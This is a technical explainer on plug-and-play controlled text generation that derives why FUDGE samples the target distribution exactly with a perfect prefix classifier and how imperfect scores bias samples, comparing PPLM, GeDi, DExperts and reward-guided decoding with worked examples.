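# Plug-and-play controlled text generation: FUDGE, MuCoLa and the biases of their samples

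## Steering a frozen language model towards a target distribution

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to produce text with a chosen property, or attribute, such as a topic, a positive tone or a rhyme at the end of a line. Plug-and-play methods do this without changing the weights of the language model, which is called the base model. They act only during generation, combining the base model's probabilities with scores from a second, usually much smaller model that rates text for the attribute. The name comes from *Plug and Play Language Models* by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), which guided a pretrained model using only a user's list of topic words or a single learned layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the base model.

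A steered model can produce fluent text with the desired attribute but in the wrong proportions, for instance by using a few openings far too often. Measuring this error requires a target distribution that defines the right proportions. Much of the literature uses the base model's distribution over texts, reweighted by how well each text satisfies the attribute.

### Generating text and scoring it

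A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It treats a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for any unfinished text, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One special token ends the text. The probability of a finished text x with tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

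To generate text, the model computes a real number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws the next token at random according to them. It appends this token and repeats until it draws the end marker. This procedure, called ancestral sampling, produces each text x with probability exactly p(x). Many common decoding settings distort this distribution before any steering begins. Top-k sampling, for example, discards all but the k most likely tokens at each step.

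The procedure does not take into account what the finished text will be like. An attribute classifier supplies that information by giving a text a score, such as the probability that it is formal. Hand-written rules can also do this. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) used a rule-based checker to test whether the second line of a couplet had the right metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence.

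The alternative to steering is to train the attribute into the model. Yang and Klein point out that fine-tuning on, say, formal text also teaches the model the other peculiarities of that text, and that each new attribute may need its own round of training. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) adds that training requires labelled data and computation, and that the resulting control works only for the model that was trained. A classifier outside the model avoids many of these problems. FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities, so a user can swap in a larger model that divides text into the same tokens, and can combine several attributes by adding their log-probabilities. But many of the strongest models are available only through services that return finished text without token probabilities. For such models, Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on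 Machine Learning*, describe a method in which the closed model generates candidate sentences and a small trained model selects which ones to extend.

### The target distribution

Let φ(x) be a non-negative score for how well the finished text x satisfies the attribute. This score is the potential. The target distribution, in the notation of Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, is

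σ(x) = p(x)φ(x) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x)φ(x) over all texts x.

Dividing by the normalising constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If the attribute is binary, φ(x) is 1 for texts that have it and 0 for the rest, and σ is the base model's distribution conditioned on the attribute. A graded potential might be a classifier's probability or the exponential of a reward. The same formula can serve different purposes. Zhao and colleagues list human preference scores and checks of correct reasoning as possible potentials, but also indicators of bad behaviour, for researchers who want to draw harmful outputs from a model in order to test or retrain it.

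Among texts that satisfy the attribute, σ preserves the base model's relative preferences. Satisfying the attribute alone doesn't guarantee this, since a program that printed the same positive review every time would satisfy "positive review" perfectly. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two sentences that both pass the check, one placing the first cultivation of potatoes in South America and the other in Africa. If the base model makes the South American sentence 100 times likelier, it remains exactly 100 times likelier under σ. Steering towards σ therefore keeps the model's knowledge intact among the texts that pass, which other distributions over those texts do not do in general.

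In a two-token example, the first token is A or B, with probability 0.5 each. The second token is g with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The attribute is "ends in g".

| Text | Base model p | Potential φ | p × φ | Target σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then g | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A, then another token | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then g | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| B, then another token | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
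| Sum | 1 | | Z = 0.50 | 1 |

The base model starts half of its texts with A, but only 10% of texts from the target distribution start with A. Although the attribute depends only on the last token, it changes the correct probabilities for the first token.

### Rejection sampling and its price

For a yes-or-no attribute, a simple way to sample σ exactly is to generate texts from the base model and keep only those that have the attribute. The probability that an attempt produces the text x and x is kept is p(x)φ(x). Summing this over all texts gives Z, the probability that an attempt yields a kept text. A kept text is therefore x with probability p(x)φ(x)/Z, which is σ(x). In the example, 100 attempts yield on average 5 kept texts that start with A and 45 that start with B, or 10% and 90% of those kept.

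The attempts are independent and each passes with probability Z, so a text takes 1/Z attempts on average, as Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. That is two attempts in the example, but real attributes can take far more. When Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small open model, about one in 435 contained the required string "amazing". In a second task, a GPT-2 model had to bring a story with a gloomy opening to a very happy end, and about one in 200 attempts succeeded. For program code and other structured formats, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, put the typical acceptance rate below 1% in many domains. Combining attributes lowers the rate quickly. If three independent attributes each hold in 5% of texts, all three hold in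 one text out of 8,000. Since 1/Z is only an average, no fixed number of attempts guarantees a success, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) stresses.

If a graded potential φ has a known upper bound M, the sampler accepts each text x with probability φ(x)/M and draws an average of M/Z texts for each one it accepts. Without a known bound, the method does not apply.

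Rejection guarantees the attribute whatever the source of the texts, but it yields σ only if they come from the base model itself. Asking for the attribute in a prompt raises the acceptance rate without training, but it also changes the distribution of the accepted texts. Kim and colleagues prompted the model for texts containing "amazing" and discarded the failures as before. The remaining texts resembled one another much more than true samples of σ did, scoring 0.193 on a measure of shared four-word sequences, against 0.057 for the target. They also tended to use the word near the beginning, whereas in the target it appeared fairly evenly throughout.

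Computing Z exactly is impractical because the sum has one term for every possible text. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, count |Σ|ᴺ terms for texts of N tokens from a vocabulary Σ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 30, that is about 10¹⁴¹ texts. Z is easier to estimate from the share of passing texts in a large sample. Kim and colleagues used about a million samples for their estimate. But a single estimate of Z is not enough to sample from σ token by token. That requires the target's probability for each next token, which is a ratio of two such sums, with new sums at every step.

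There is probably no general way around this. Kim and colleagues proved that, if P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly), then for some base models and some efficient checkers no efficient token-by-token model has the distribution σ. In their construction, the base model writes a logic problem followed by a proposed solution, and the checker tests the solution. An efficient token-by-token model of σ would give positive probability only to problems that have a solution, so computing its probability for a problem would quickly show whether a solution exists. This worst-case result does not show that formality or topic is equally hard. Kim and colleagues also note that, for very simple base models that look back only a few words, the exact answer is computable for attributes such as the presence of a given word.

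### Two families of approximation

Plug-and-play methods accept some approximation in exchange for speed, and they fall into two broad families.

Token-level methods still generate text from left to right, but they change the probabilities used to sample each token. FUDGE multiplies each candidate token's probability by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) groups FUDGE with PPLM, GeDi and DExperts. PPLM (Dathathri et al.) uses gradients from an attribute model to shift the base model's internal activations, GeDi guides token selection with generative discriminators, and DExperts combines the predictions of an expert and an "anti-expert" model. In ordinary left-to-right generation, none of these methods revises a token after choosing it.

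Energy-based methods work on whole texts. They give each text an energy U(x), low for wanted texts, and set its target probability proportional to exp(−U(x)). In the formulation of Du and colleagues, the energy is a sum:

U(x) = −log p(x) + U₁(x) + U₂(x) + …

with one term for the base model and one for each constraint. Choosing −log φ(x) as the constraint term gives back p(x)φ(x), so the two families can share the same target σ. To sample from it, energy-based methods run a Markov chain, a process that repeatedly makes a random change to the current text. The chain converges to the target under two conditions: it must be able to reach every text from any starting point, with no fixed cycle in its visits, and a step must leave the target distribution unchanged. Z is not needed, because comparing two texts takes only the ratio of their probabilities, in which Z cancels.

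Random changes to a sentence nearly always make it worse, so a chain that proposes them hardly moves. Gradients of the energy indicate which changes would help. *COLD Decoding* (2022) uses them to update a sequence of "soft" tokens, which it converts to text at the end. MuCoLa, from *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022), takes gradient steps with added noise on the vectors that represent the tokens. Both methods differentiate through the base model, so they need more access to it than FUDGE does.

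### Bias, noise and three kinds of repetition

Suppose a user draws 100 texts from the exact target in the two-token example and counts those that start with A. The expected share is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. With 10,000 texts, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, because random noise averages out over more samples. If another sampler starts 30% of its texts with A, the share measured from 10,000 texts will typically be within about half a point of 30%. The 20-point gap from the target is sampling bias, which drawing more texts does not reduce.

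Whether "sampling more" helps therefore depends on what one repeats.

- **Independent reruns** start the whole method afresh for the same prompt and attribute. The outputs are independent draws from the method's own distribution, call it q, and their averages converge to those of q. If q differs from σ, the difference stays.
- **Running one Markov chain longer** changes q itself. The chain's distribution moves towards its stationary distribution, the one that a further step leaves unchanged. If that is σ, the bias shrinks with every step; if it is something else, a longer run only arrives there.
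- **Drawing several candidates and choosing among them** also changes q, in a way that depends on the rule of choice.

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) explain the convergence theorem for a standard class of chains in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*. If one runs a chain for n steps, keeps the last text and repeats, the distribution of the kept texts approaches the target as n grows. More reruns are no substitute for longer runs, because a thousand reruns of 50 steps each are still draws from the 50-step distribution. The theorem does not specify how large n must be, and a chain can appear to have settled when it has missed important regions. Successive texts from one chain also resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent texts.

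The common way to choose among candidates is best-of-N, which draws N texts from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. For scores without ties, Dai and Du give the resulting distribution as N · p(x) · F(x)ᴺ⁻¹, where F(x) is the share of the base model's texts that score below x. Raising N shifts the output further towards the top scores, and the distribution does not in general converge to σ. Sampling one of the N candidates with probability proportional to φ does converge to σ as N grows.

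### Measuring the distance to the target

Several quantities measure how far a method's distribution q is from the target σ. Total variation distance is half the sum of |σ(x) − q(x)| over all texts, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(σ‖q) is the average of log(σ(x)/q(x)) over texts drawn from the target, and is large when q gives too little probability to texts that are likely under σ. The reverse divergence KL(q‖σ) is the average of log(q(x)/σ(x)) over texts drawn from q, and is large when the method produces texts that are unlikely under σ. Both divergences are zero for identical distributions and have no upper limit. A method that covers only part of the target can still have a small reverse divergence, which is why Zhao and colleagues estimate both.

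In the two-token example, the measures give very different values for the unsteered base model. Its total variation distance from σ is 0.5. KL(σ‖p) is log 2, or about 0.69, because every passing text is twice as likely under σ as under the base model. KL(p‖σ) is infinite because half of the base model's probability is on texts that are impossible under σ. For any yes-or-no attribute, KL(σ‖p) equals −log Z. Kim and colleagues show that no other distribution confined to passing texts has a smaller KL divergence from p, so by this measure σ distorts the base model as little as possible while guaranteeing the attribute.

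These distances require probabilities, or good estimates of them, that often cannot be obtained for long texts. Evaluations such as Yang and Klein's instead use scores that are easy to compute from samples but do not compare q with σ. The success rate is the share of outputs that a checker judges to have the attribute. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a language model assigns to the output, so lower values mean more predictable text. Yang and Klein steered GPT2-Medium and computed perplexity with the older GPT. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences across all outputs, divided by the total number of words.

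## FUDGE: reweighting each next token with a prefix classifier

FUDGE (short for Future Discriminators for Generation) multiplies each candidate token's probability by the estimated chance that the finished text will have the attribute. Yang and Klein derived this rule from Bayes' theorem. If s is the text so far and a is the attribute, then

P(token | s, a) = P(token | s) · P(a | s + token) / P(a | s)

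The base model supplies P(token | s). A prefix classifier, usually a small network that reads unfinished text, estimates P(a | s + token). FUDGE multiplies the two for each candidate token and rescales the products to sum to one. The denominator, P(a | s), is the same for every candidate, so it drops out in the rescaling.

Earlier methods of this kind scored the text up to and including the next token, whereas FUDGE predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. In one of Yang and Klein's examples, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "fear". After seven syllables, it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable, where the line had to end. A score based only on the current text would not favor "pretty", because "pretty" does not rhyme with "fear".

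### Training and decoding

The training data are finished texts with a yes-or-no label. Yang and Klein cut each text after every token and gave each resulting prefix the label of the whole text. A formal sentence of twelve tokens thus yields twelve training examples labelled "formal", even though its first word may fit any style. Short prefixes therefore get noisy labels, but the noise averages out. If 30% of the training texts that begin with "I want" are formal, a classifier minimises the standard log loss by giving this opening a score of 0.3, which is the probability the rule uses.

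This probability depends on who wrote the training texts. The rule requires the share of the base model's continuations that have the attribute, so ideally the training texts also come from the base model. For their poetry and topic experiments, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT2-Medium, the model they wanted to steer. They trained their formality classifier on sentences written by people, so it estimated how likely a person's continuation was to be formal, rather than the translation model's.

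At each step of generation, FUDGE does the following:

1. The base model computes its probabilities for the next token, and the method keeps the 200 likeliest candidates.
2. The classifier scores the text so far with each of the 200 candidates appended.
3. The method multiplies each candidate's probability by its score and rescales the 200 products to sum to one. In practice it adds logarithms, which is numerically more stable.
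4. It draws a token from the result, appends it and starts again.

Scoring only the top 200 tokens saves time, since the classifier would otherwise have to score the whole vocabulary at each step. But FUDGE then cannot generate any text containing a token outside the top 200, however well the text would satisfy the attribute.

### Why a perfect classifier gives the target exactly

Let V(s) be the average of the potential φ over all the ways in which the base model might complete the prefix s. For a yes-or-no attribute, V(s) is the probability P(a | s). Suppose that the classifier returns V exactly and that the method considers every token. It then draws the token t after the prefix s with probability

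q(t | s) = p(t | s) · V(s + t) / V(s)

V(s) is the correct divisor because every completion of s passes through some next token. Averaging V(s + t) over the next tokens, with the base model's probabilities as weights, therefore gives V(s). The probability of a whole text x with n tokens is the product of these steps:

q(x) = p(x) · [V(x₁) / V(∅)] · [V(x₁x₂) / V(x₁)] · … · [V(x₁…xₙ) / V(x₁…xₙ₋₁)]

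where ∅ is the empty prefix. Each intermediate value occurs once as a numerator and once as a denominator, and cancels. Only V(x₁…xₙ) and V(∅) remain. The text is finished at x₁…xₙ, so there is nothing left to average and V(x₁…xₙ) is φ(x). V(∅) is the average of φ over everything the base model writes, which is Z. Hence q(x) = p(x)φ(x)/Z, the target distribution σ.

In the two-token example, the chance of ending in g is V(A) = 0.1 after A and V(B) = 0.9 after B. The products for the first token are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for A and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for B. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 0.5, gives 10% for A and 90% for B. At the second token, V is 1 for g and 0 for anything else, so every text ends in g. FUDGE therefore produces "A, then g" with probability 0.10 and "B, then g" with probability 0.90, which are their probabilities under σ.

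*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) states the result for any non-negative potential, citing FUDGE. It also shows that exact values of V can make sampling exponentially faster than generating whole texts and rejecting the failures. One toy model in the paper generates random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the attribute is that the string contains no c. A 30-letter string passes with probability (2/3)³⁰, or about once in 190,000 attempts. With exact values, a sampler can reject each c as soon as it appears, which takes 1.5 draws per letter on average, or 45 for the whole string.

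V is hard to compute because even V(∅) is the sum Z, which is impractical to calculate. In practice, a trained network approximates V, and its errors can grow over the course of the text.

### Combining attributes

To impose several attributes at once, FUDGE trains a classifier for each and adds their log-probabilities to that of the base model. A user can thus combine classifiers even if none was trained on texts with all the attributes. Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities P(a₁ | s) and P(a₂ | s). This product equals the probability of both attributes together only if they are conditionally independent given the prefix s. That is, at every prefix, knowing whether the finished text has one attribute must not change the probability of the other.

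When the attributes are not independent given the prefix, multiplying the classifiers' probabilities can favour the wrong token. Suppose the base model gives tokens C and D equal probability. After C, half of the continuations have both attributes and the other half have neither. After D, each attribute holds in 60% of continuations, independently of the other. Both attributes hold in 50% of continuations after C and 36% after D, so C should score higher. But the products are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for C and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for D, so FUDGE scores D higher, even though each classifier is perfect on its own. Yang and Klein treated the metre, rhyme and ending of a line as roughly independent, which seems reasonable, and acknowledged that the assumption may be imperfect for words belonging to one topic.

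### The experiments of 2021

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topic control and translation. The first two tasks used GPT2-Medium, which has 345 million parameters and is tiny by 2026 standards. The scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experimental designs show what the method can do and that the tests were far from measuring the distribution of its samples.

In the poetry task, the model received the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. A rule-based checker tested for iambic pentameter (ten syllables with every second one stressed), rhyme and a sentence ending. FUDGE used a separate classifier for each property. The training texts contained essentially no correct couplets, so FUDGE had to combine the properties by adding the three classifiers' scores. One baseline was GPT2-Medium fine-tuned on similar texts,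 with the three properties stated at the start. The other was PPLM, the gradient-based method of Dathathri and colleagues.

In the topic task, each model continued 20 neutral openings three times for each of seven topics, producing 420 texts of 80 tokens. A list of words defined each topic. Counting these words would reward a model for repeating them, so Yang and Klein counted distinct words from a second, hidden list of related words.

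| Method | Couplets: success rate | Couplets: perplexity | Topics: hidden words per text | Topics: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium, unsteered | 0 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.21 | 55.8 | 0.28 | 24.9 |
| PPLM | 0 | 60.8 | 0.48 | 43.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 70.9 | 0.59 | 40.7 |

FUDGE completed twice as many couplets as fine-tuning (p < 0.0001). PPLM completed none, and its metre and rhyme classifiers were very poor. Yang and Klein suspected that GPT-2's last layer, the only part these classifiers read, does not hold the relevant information in an easily usable form. Shakespeare's lines scored only 0.45 because the checker rejects loose rhymes, dropped syllables and words missing from a modern pronouncing dictionary.

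The success rate is evidence that FUDGE's samples are biased. Every couplet under σ passes the check, so a success rate of 0.44 means that the total variation distance between FUDGE's distribution and σ, averaged over the 154 prompts, is at least 0.56. FUDGE may also produce the passing couplets in the wrong proportions, but the experiment did not measure this. The rise in perplexity from 44.3 to 70.9 is not by itself evidence of bias, because GPT-2 rarely writes rhymed verse, and even perfect samples from σ might be much less predictable than its ordinary output.

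On topics, FUDGE's lead over PPLM was smaller (p = 0.04), but in paired comparisons human judges found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic and only 45% of PPLM's. They also rated FUDGE slightly higher for fluency. Generating all 420 texts took FUDGE 15 minutes and PPLM a few hours. A simpler baseline, which added a fixed bonus to the logit of every listed word, often got stuck repeating the list and used 0.14 hidden words per text, fewer than the unsteered model.

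The topic version departs from the Bayes rule in two ways. First, requiring every listed word to appear would be too strict, so Yang and Klein approximated a requirement for four random words from the list. They multiplied the average of the words' log-probabilities by four, which does not give the log-probability that four random words appear. Second, the classifier predicts whether a word will occur from the current token onwards, so that the text stays on topic after the first mention. Because the predicted event changes as the text grows, the ratios in the proof no longer cancel, and even perfect predictions would not yield samples from a target of the form p(x)φ(x)/Z.

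Increasing the multiplier from four to eight raised the number of hidden words from 0.59 to 0.76 and perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5. Yang and Klein also varied the number of candidates that the classifier scores. With 100, 200 and 400 candidates, the texts contained 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61 hidden words, with perplexities of 48.9, 40.7 and 49.4. By these measures, scoring 400 candidates instead of 200 has little benefit.

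The translation task was to turn informal Spanish telephone conversations into formal English, using a ready-made translation system as the base model. Yang and Klein measured accuracy with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100, and formality with a second classifier trained on sentences from a different domain. FUDGE made modest gains without losing content, raising average formality from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU from 16.98 to 17.96. After they fine-tuned the translation system on similar conversations, FUDGE raised formality from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU barely changed, from 22.03 to 22.18. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style-transfer model raised formality to at least 0.96 but cut BLEU by more than half, because the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

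None of these experiments could have produced exact samples from σ, even with a perfect classifier. In the poetry and topic tasks, all methods drew each token from only the ten most likely. In the translation task, they always took the most likely token, so repeating a run would give the same output. The tests measured how well FUDGE achieves an attribute at a given level of fluency, not whether it generates texts in the proportions σ assigns them.

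### What related methods multiply or modify

Users often want stronger control than Bayes' rule provides. Yang and Klein mention multiplying the classifier's log-scores by a constant, but they did not do so because the result would no longer be the conditional distribution. Several related methods do something similar.

PPLM changes the language model's internal state instead of multiplying its probabilities by a classifier's score. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for earlier tokens and uses them to predict later ones. Before each new token, PPLM shifts these vectors by three to ten gradient steps towards a higher attribute score. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the new predictions close to the original ones, and PPLM samples from a weighted geometric mean of the original and new distributions. No simple formula describes the effect on a given token. PPLM is also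 slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) measured 3.1 seconds per token with PPLM on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL, against 0.06 seconds for the model alone.

GeDi took 0.095 seconds. It builds its classifier from a small language model that writes text with or without the attribute, depending on a control code. GeDi runs this model once with each code to get two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, then uses Bayes' theorem to convert them into the probability that the text belongs to the desired class. FUDGE's classifier has to process each candidate separately. If the small model exactly reproduced the base model's texts with and without the attribute, GeDi's calculation would return V. But GeDi also raises the classifier's probability to a power ω greater than 1, adjusts it for the length of the text and removes low-scoring tokens. These changes strengthen or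 stabilise control but depart from the Bayes rule.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α. P⁺ is the token's probability under an "expert" model trained on desirable text, P⁻ is its probability under an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text, and α sets the strength. With ideal models, Bayes' theorem implies that P⁺/P⁻ is the factor by which the token changes the odds of the attribute, V/(1 − V). So DExperts in effect weights tokens by odds, while FUDGE weights them by probabilities, and odds differ more sharply between tokens than probabilities do.

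Strong weighting can work very well when the goal is only to avoid something. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations and recorded the toxicity of the worst one on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.527 for unsteered GPT-2, 0.520 for PPLM, 0.363 for GeDi and 0.314 for DExperts. They ran PPLM on only a tenth of the prompts because it takes so much computation. DExperts also reduced the average for a small version of GPT-3 from 0.525 to 0.293, even though the API returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

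Later methods replace the probability of an attribute with an expected reward, which can be any numerical score. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) adds β times a predicted reward to the logits of the most likely tokens, which multiplies their probabilities by e^(β × reward). Like FUDGE, RAD trains its reward model on all prefixes, but it gives later prefixes more weight. The reward model reads text in one direction, so it can reuse its earlier computations and process only the new token. The added computation matters less as the base model grows. With a GPT-2 Small reward model, RAD took 3.4 times as much computation as ordinary generation for GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much for LLaMA 65B.

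Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, used the same kind of factor, e^(λV), where V is now the expected final reward and λ the strength. They also gave a theoretical justification for FUDGE's training method. If the base model generates the training texts and the scorer is trained with squared error, the gradients are on average the same as if each prefix were labelled with its true V, because the final rewards for a given prefix average to V.

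The factor e^(λV) exactly solves a problem posed separately for each token, which is to raise the expected reward without moving too far from the base model's next-token distribution. Mudgal and colleagues note that the corresponding problem for whole texts is different. Its solution is p(x)e^(λr(x)), rescaled to sum to one, where r(x) is the reward. Sampling from this solution exactly requires averaging the exponentiated rewards, but the token-by-token rule exponentiates the average reward. If the reward in the two-token example is 1 for texts that end in g and 0 for the rest, and λ = 5, then 10.5% of texts from the whole-text solution start with A, compared with only 1.8% from the token-by-token rule.

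The table applies each factor to the first token of the same example, assuming perfect classifiers and experts. The strengths are chosen for easy arithmetic, and the GeDi row leaves out the length adjustment and token removal.

| Method | Factor on a token's probability | Share of texts that start with A |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 50% |
| FUDGE | V | 10% |
| GeDi, ω = 2 | V^ω | 1.2% |
| DExperts, α = 1 | (P⁺/P⁻)^α | 1.2% |
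| RAD and controlled decoding, β = λ = 5 | e^(βV) or e^(λV) | 1.8% |

Only FUDGE's factor gives the 10% that σ requires. The others nearly eliminate A.

Mudgal and colleagues also used their scorer to choose among blocks of tokens. The base model writes several candidate blocks of a few tokens each, the method keeps the highest-scoring one, and generation continues from there. When the goal was longer replies, choosing among six blocks at a time worked about as well as writing 50 complete replies and keeping the best. When the goal was helpful and harmless replies, choosing among blocks improved results substantially, while reweighting single tokens helped little. On held-out pairs of replies in this second task, the scorers matched human preferences only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training signal.

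### Prefix scorers in 2025 and 2026

Prompting has replaced classifiers for much of what the 2021 experiments did, at least with large models, but small models still benefit from steering. For example, a chatbot for language learners should use the grammar that its user is practising. Glandorf, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots*, applied FUDGE to Llama3-8B-Instruct with one prefix classifier per grammar skill. They used the highest classifier score instead of adding the log-probabilities of all requested skills, reasoning that a skill typically spans only part of a sentence and the model should work on one at a time. The responses contained 59.3% of the requested forms.

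McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, report that this line of work reached an average of 64% by combining FUDGE with fine-tuning, falling from 87% with one requested skill to 50% with six. They replaced the trained classifiers with short programs. For the pattern "enjoy" plus a verb in -ing, a program gives an unfinished sentence a higher score if it contains "enjoy", then checks the grammar once the sentence is complete. These scores guide a set of partial texts that grow in parallel. On a separate test with five skills, the approach raised the accuracy of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 58% to as much as 98%. Teachers can also read and correct the programs, which is part of the approach's appeal.

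Other recent systems score prefixes for purposes other than style or topic. *SyRuP* (2026) uses a learned reward to rerank plausible next tokens so that a frozen model follows its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. In *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026), the model generates a short sequence of codes that identifies a product, and the scorer estimates the business value of each possible next code. Kevin Yang's thesis, *Controlling Long-Form Large Language Model Outputs* (2023), describes how he applied ideas from FUDGE to stories of several thousand words, using a controller to steer each passage towards a detailed outline.

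*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) applies the idea to models that describe images. The user sets the balance between a reward for not inventing objects and a reward for mentioning those that are present. The paper points out that scoring at arbitrary tokens can give a good description a low score merely because it breaks off in the middle of a word.

Reasoning is now a major application of prefix scoring. A model that solves a mathematics problem step by step can waste much computation on a solution that went wrong early, and a score for partial solutions can help avoid this. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes several ways to obtain such a score. Outcome-supervised value models learn the probability that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, which is FUDGE's V with correctness as the attribute. Process reward models learn from labels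 on individual steps. Where learned estimates are unreliable, a system can complete the partial solution several times and average the results.

Many of these systems use the scores to search for one good answer and discard partial solutions that score badly. Sampling from σ would instead keep each partial solution with its proper probability. Discarding a partial solution is safe only if a sound test shows that it has no correct completion, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that learned scores generally don't guarantee this.

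## How token-by-token steering misses its target

FUDGE samples the target exactly if its classifier returns V(s), the average of the potential over the base model's continuations of the prefix s. In practice, the classifier's output differs from V(s), so the samples follow a different distribution. A simple formula for that distribution shows which texts appear too often and by what factor.

### The locally normalised distribution

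Let ψ(s) be the score that a method gives to the prefix s. In FUDGE it is the classifier's output, but it could also be a grammar check that returns 1 or 0. Assume for now that the scores of finished texts are right, so that ψ(x) = φ(x), and set ψ(∅) = 1 for the empty prefix. The method multiplies each candidate's probability by its score and rescales the products to sum to one:

q(t | s) = p(t | s) · ψ(s + t) / [ψ(s) · N(s)]

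N(s) = Σ p(t | s) · ψ(s + t) / ψ(s), summed over all next tokens t.

Dividing by ψ(s) doesn't change the result, because ψ(s) is the same for every candidate, but it makes the normaliser N(s) easier to interpret. N(s) is the average score one token later, divided by the current score. With exact scores, N(s) equals Z at the empty prefix and 1 everywhere else, because averaging V over the next tokens gives V(s).

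The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. As in the exactness proof, the intermediate scores cancel, but the normalisers remain:

q(x) = p(x)φ(x) / [N(∅) · N(x₁) · … · N(x₁…xₙ₋₁)]

The target σ(x) = p(x)φ(x)/Z has the same numerator as q. Its denominator Z is the same for all texts, whereas q's denominator depends on the tokens chosen along the way. Loula and colleagues therefore call σ the global product of experts and q the local one.

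The two distributions coincide only if the product of normalisers is the same for every text that satisfies the attribute. This can happen even with crude scores. In the toy model of random strings that must not contain the letter c, a rule that blocks each c removes a third of the probability at every step. Every allowed 30-letter string therefore has the same product, (2/3)³⁰, and the rule samples exactly from the target distribution. In natural language, some openings lead to the attribute far more often than others, so the products differ.

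### The weight of a finished text

The importance weight of a sample is the ratio of its unnormalised target probability p(x)φ(x) to the probability q(x) with which the method produced it. Dividing by the formula for q(x) leaves only the normalisers:

w(x) = N(∅) · N(x₁) · … · N(x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The sampler already computes these sums to rescale its probabilities, so computing the weight takes almost no extra work. If q can produce every text that satisfies the attribute, the average weight of its samples is Σ q(x) · p(x)φ(x)/q(x) = Z. The sampler produces a text too often if its weight is below Z and too rarely if its weight is above Z. The ratio of the text's target probability to its probability under the sampler is σ(x)/q(x) = w(x)/Z.

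Weights are low for texts whose openings scored well but had few good continuations. Suppose that only one next token keeps a certain prefix valid, and the base model gives that token a probability of 0.001. Rejection sampling would nearly always discard a text that reached this prefix and start again from the beginning, often with a different opening. Local normalisation keeps the prefix and multiplies the valid token's probability by a thousand, so the text looks as if the base model could easily have produced it. If the prefix's score did not reflect the difficulty of continuing, N(s) is 0.001 at this step, and this factor lowers the weight to correct for the rescaling.

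### Imperfect scores in the two-token example

In the two-token example, where texts must end in g, the exact scores are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and 10% of the texts start with A. Suppose the classifier instead returns 0.3 after A and the correct 0.9 after B.

The products for the first token are 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for A and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for B, and they sum to N(∅) = 0.6. The method therefore starts 0.15/0.6 = 25% of its texts with A, while the target starts only 10% with A. At the second token the classifier scores finished texts and rejects everything but g, so all outputs satisfy the attribute. The success rate is 100% and doesn't reflect the error in the first token. Drawing more texts doesn't reduce that error, because it only makes the estimate of the 25% more precise. The total variation distance from the target is 0.15, and the KL divergence from the output to the target, KL(q‖σ),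 is 0.25 · log(0.25/0.10) + 0.75 · log(0.75/0.90), or about 0.09 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

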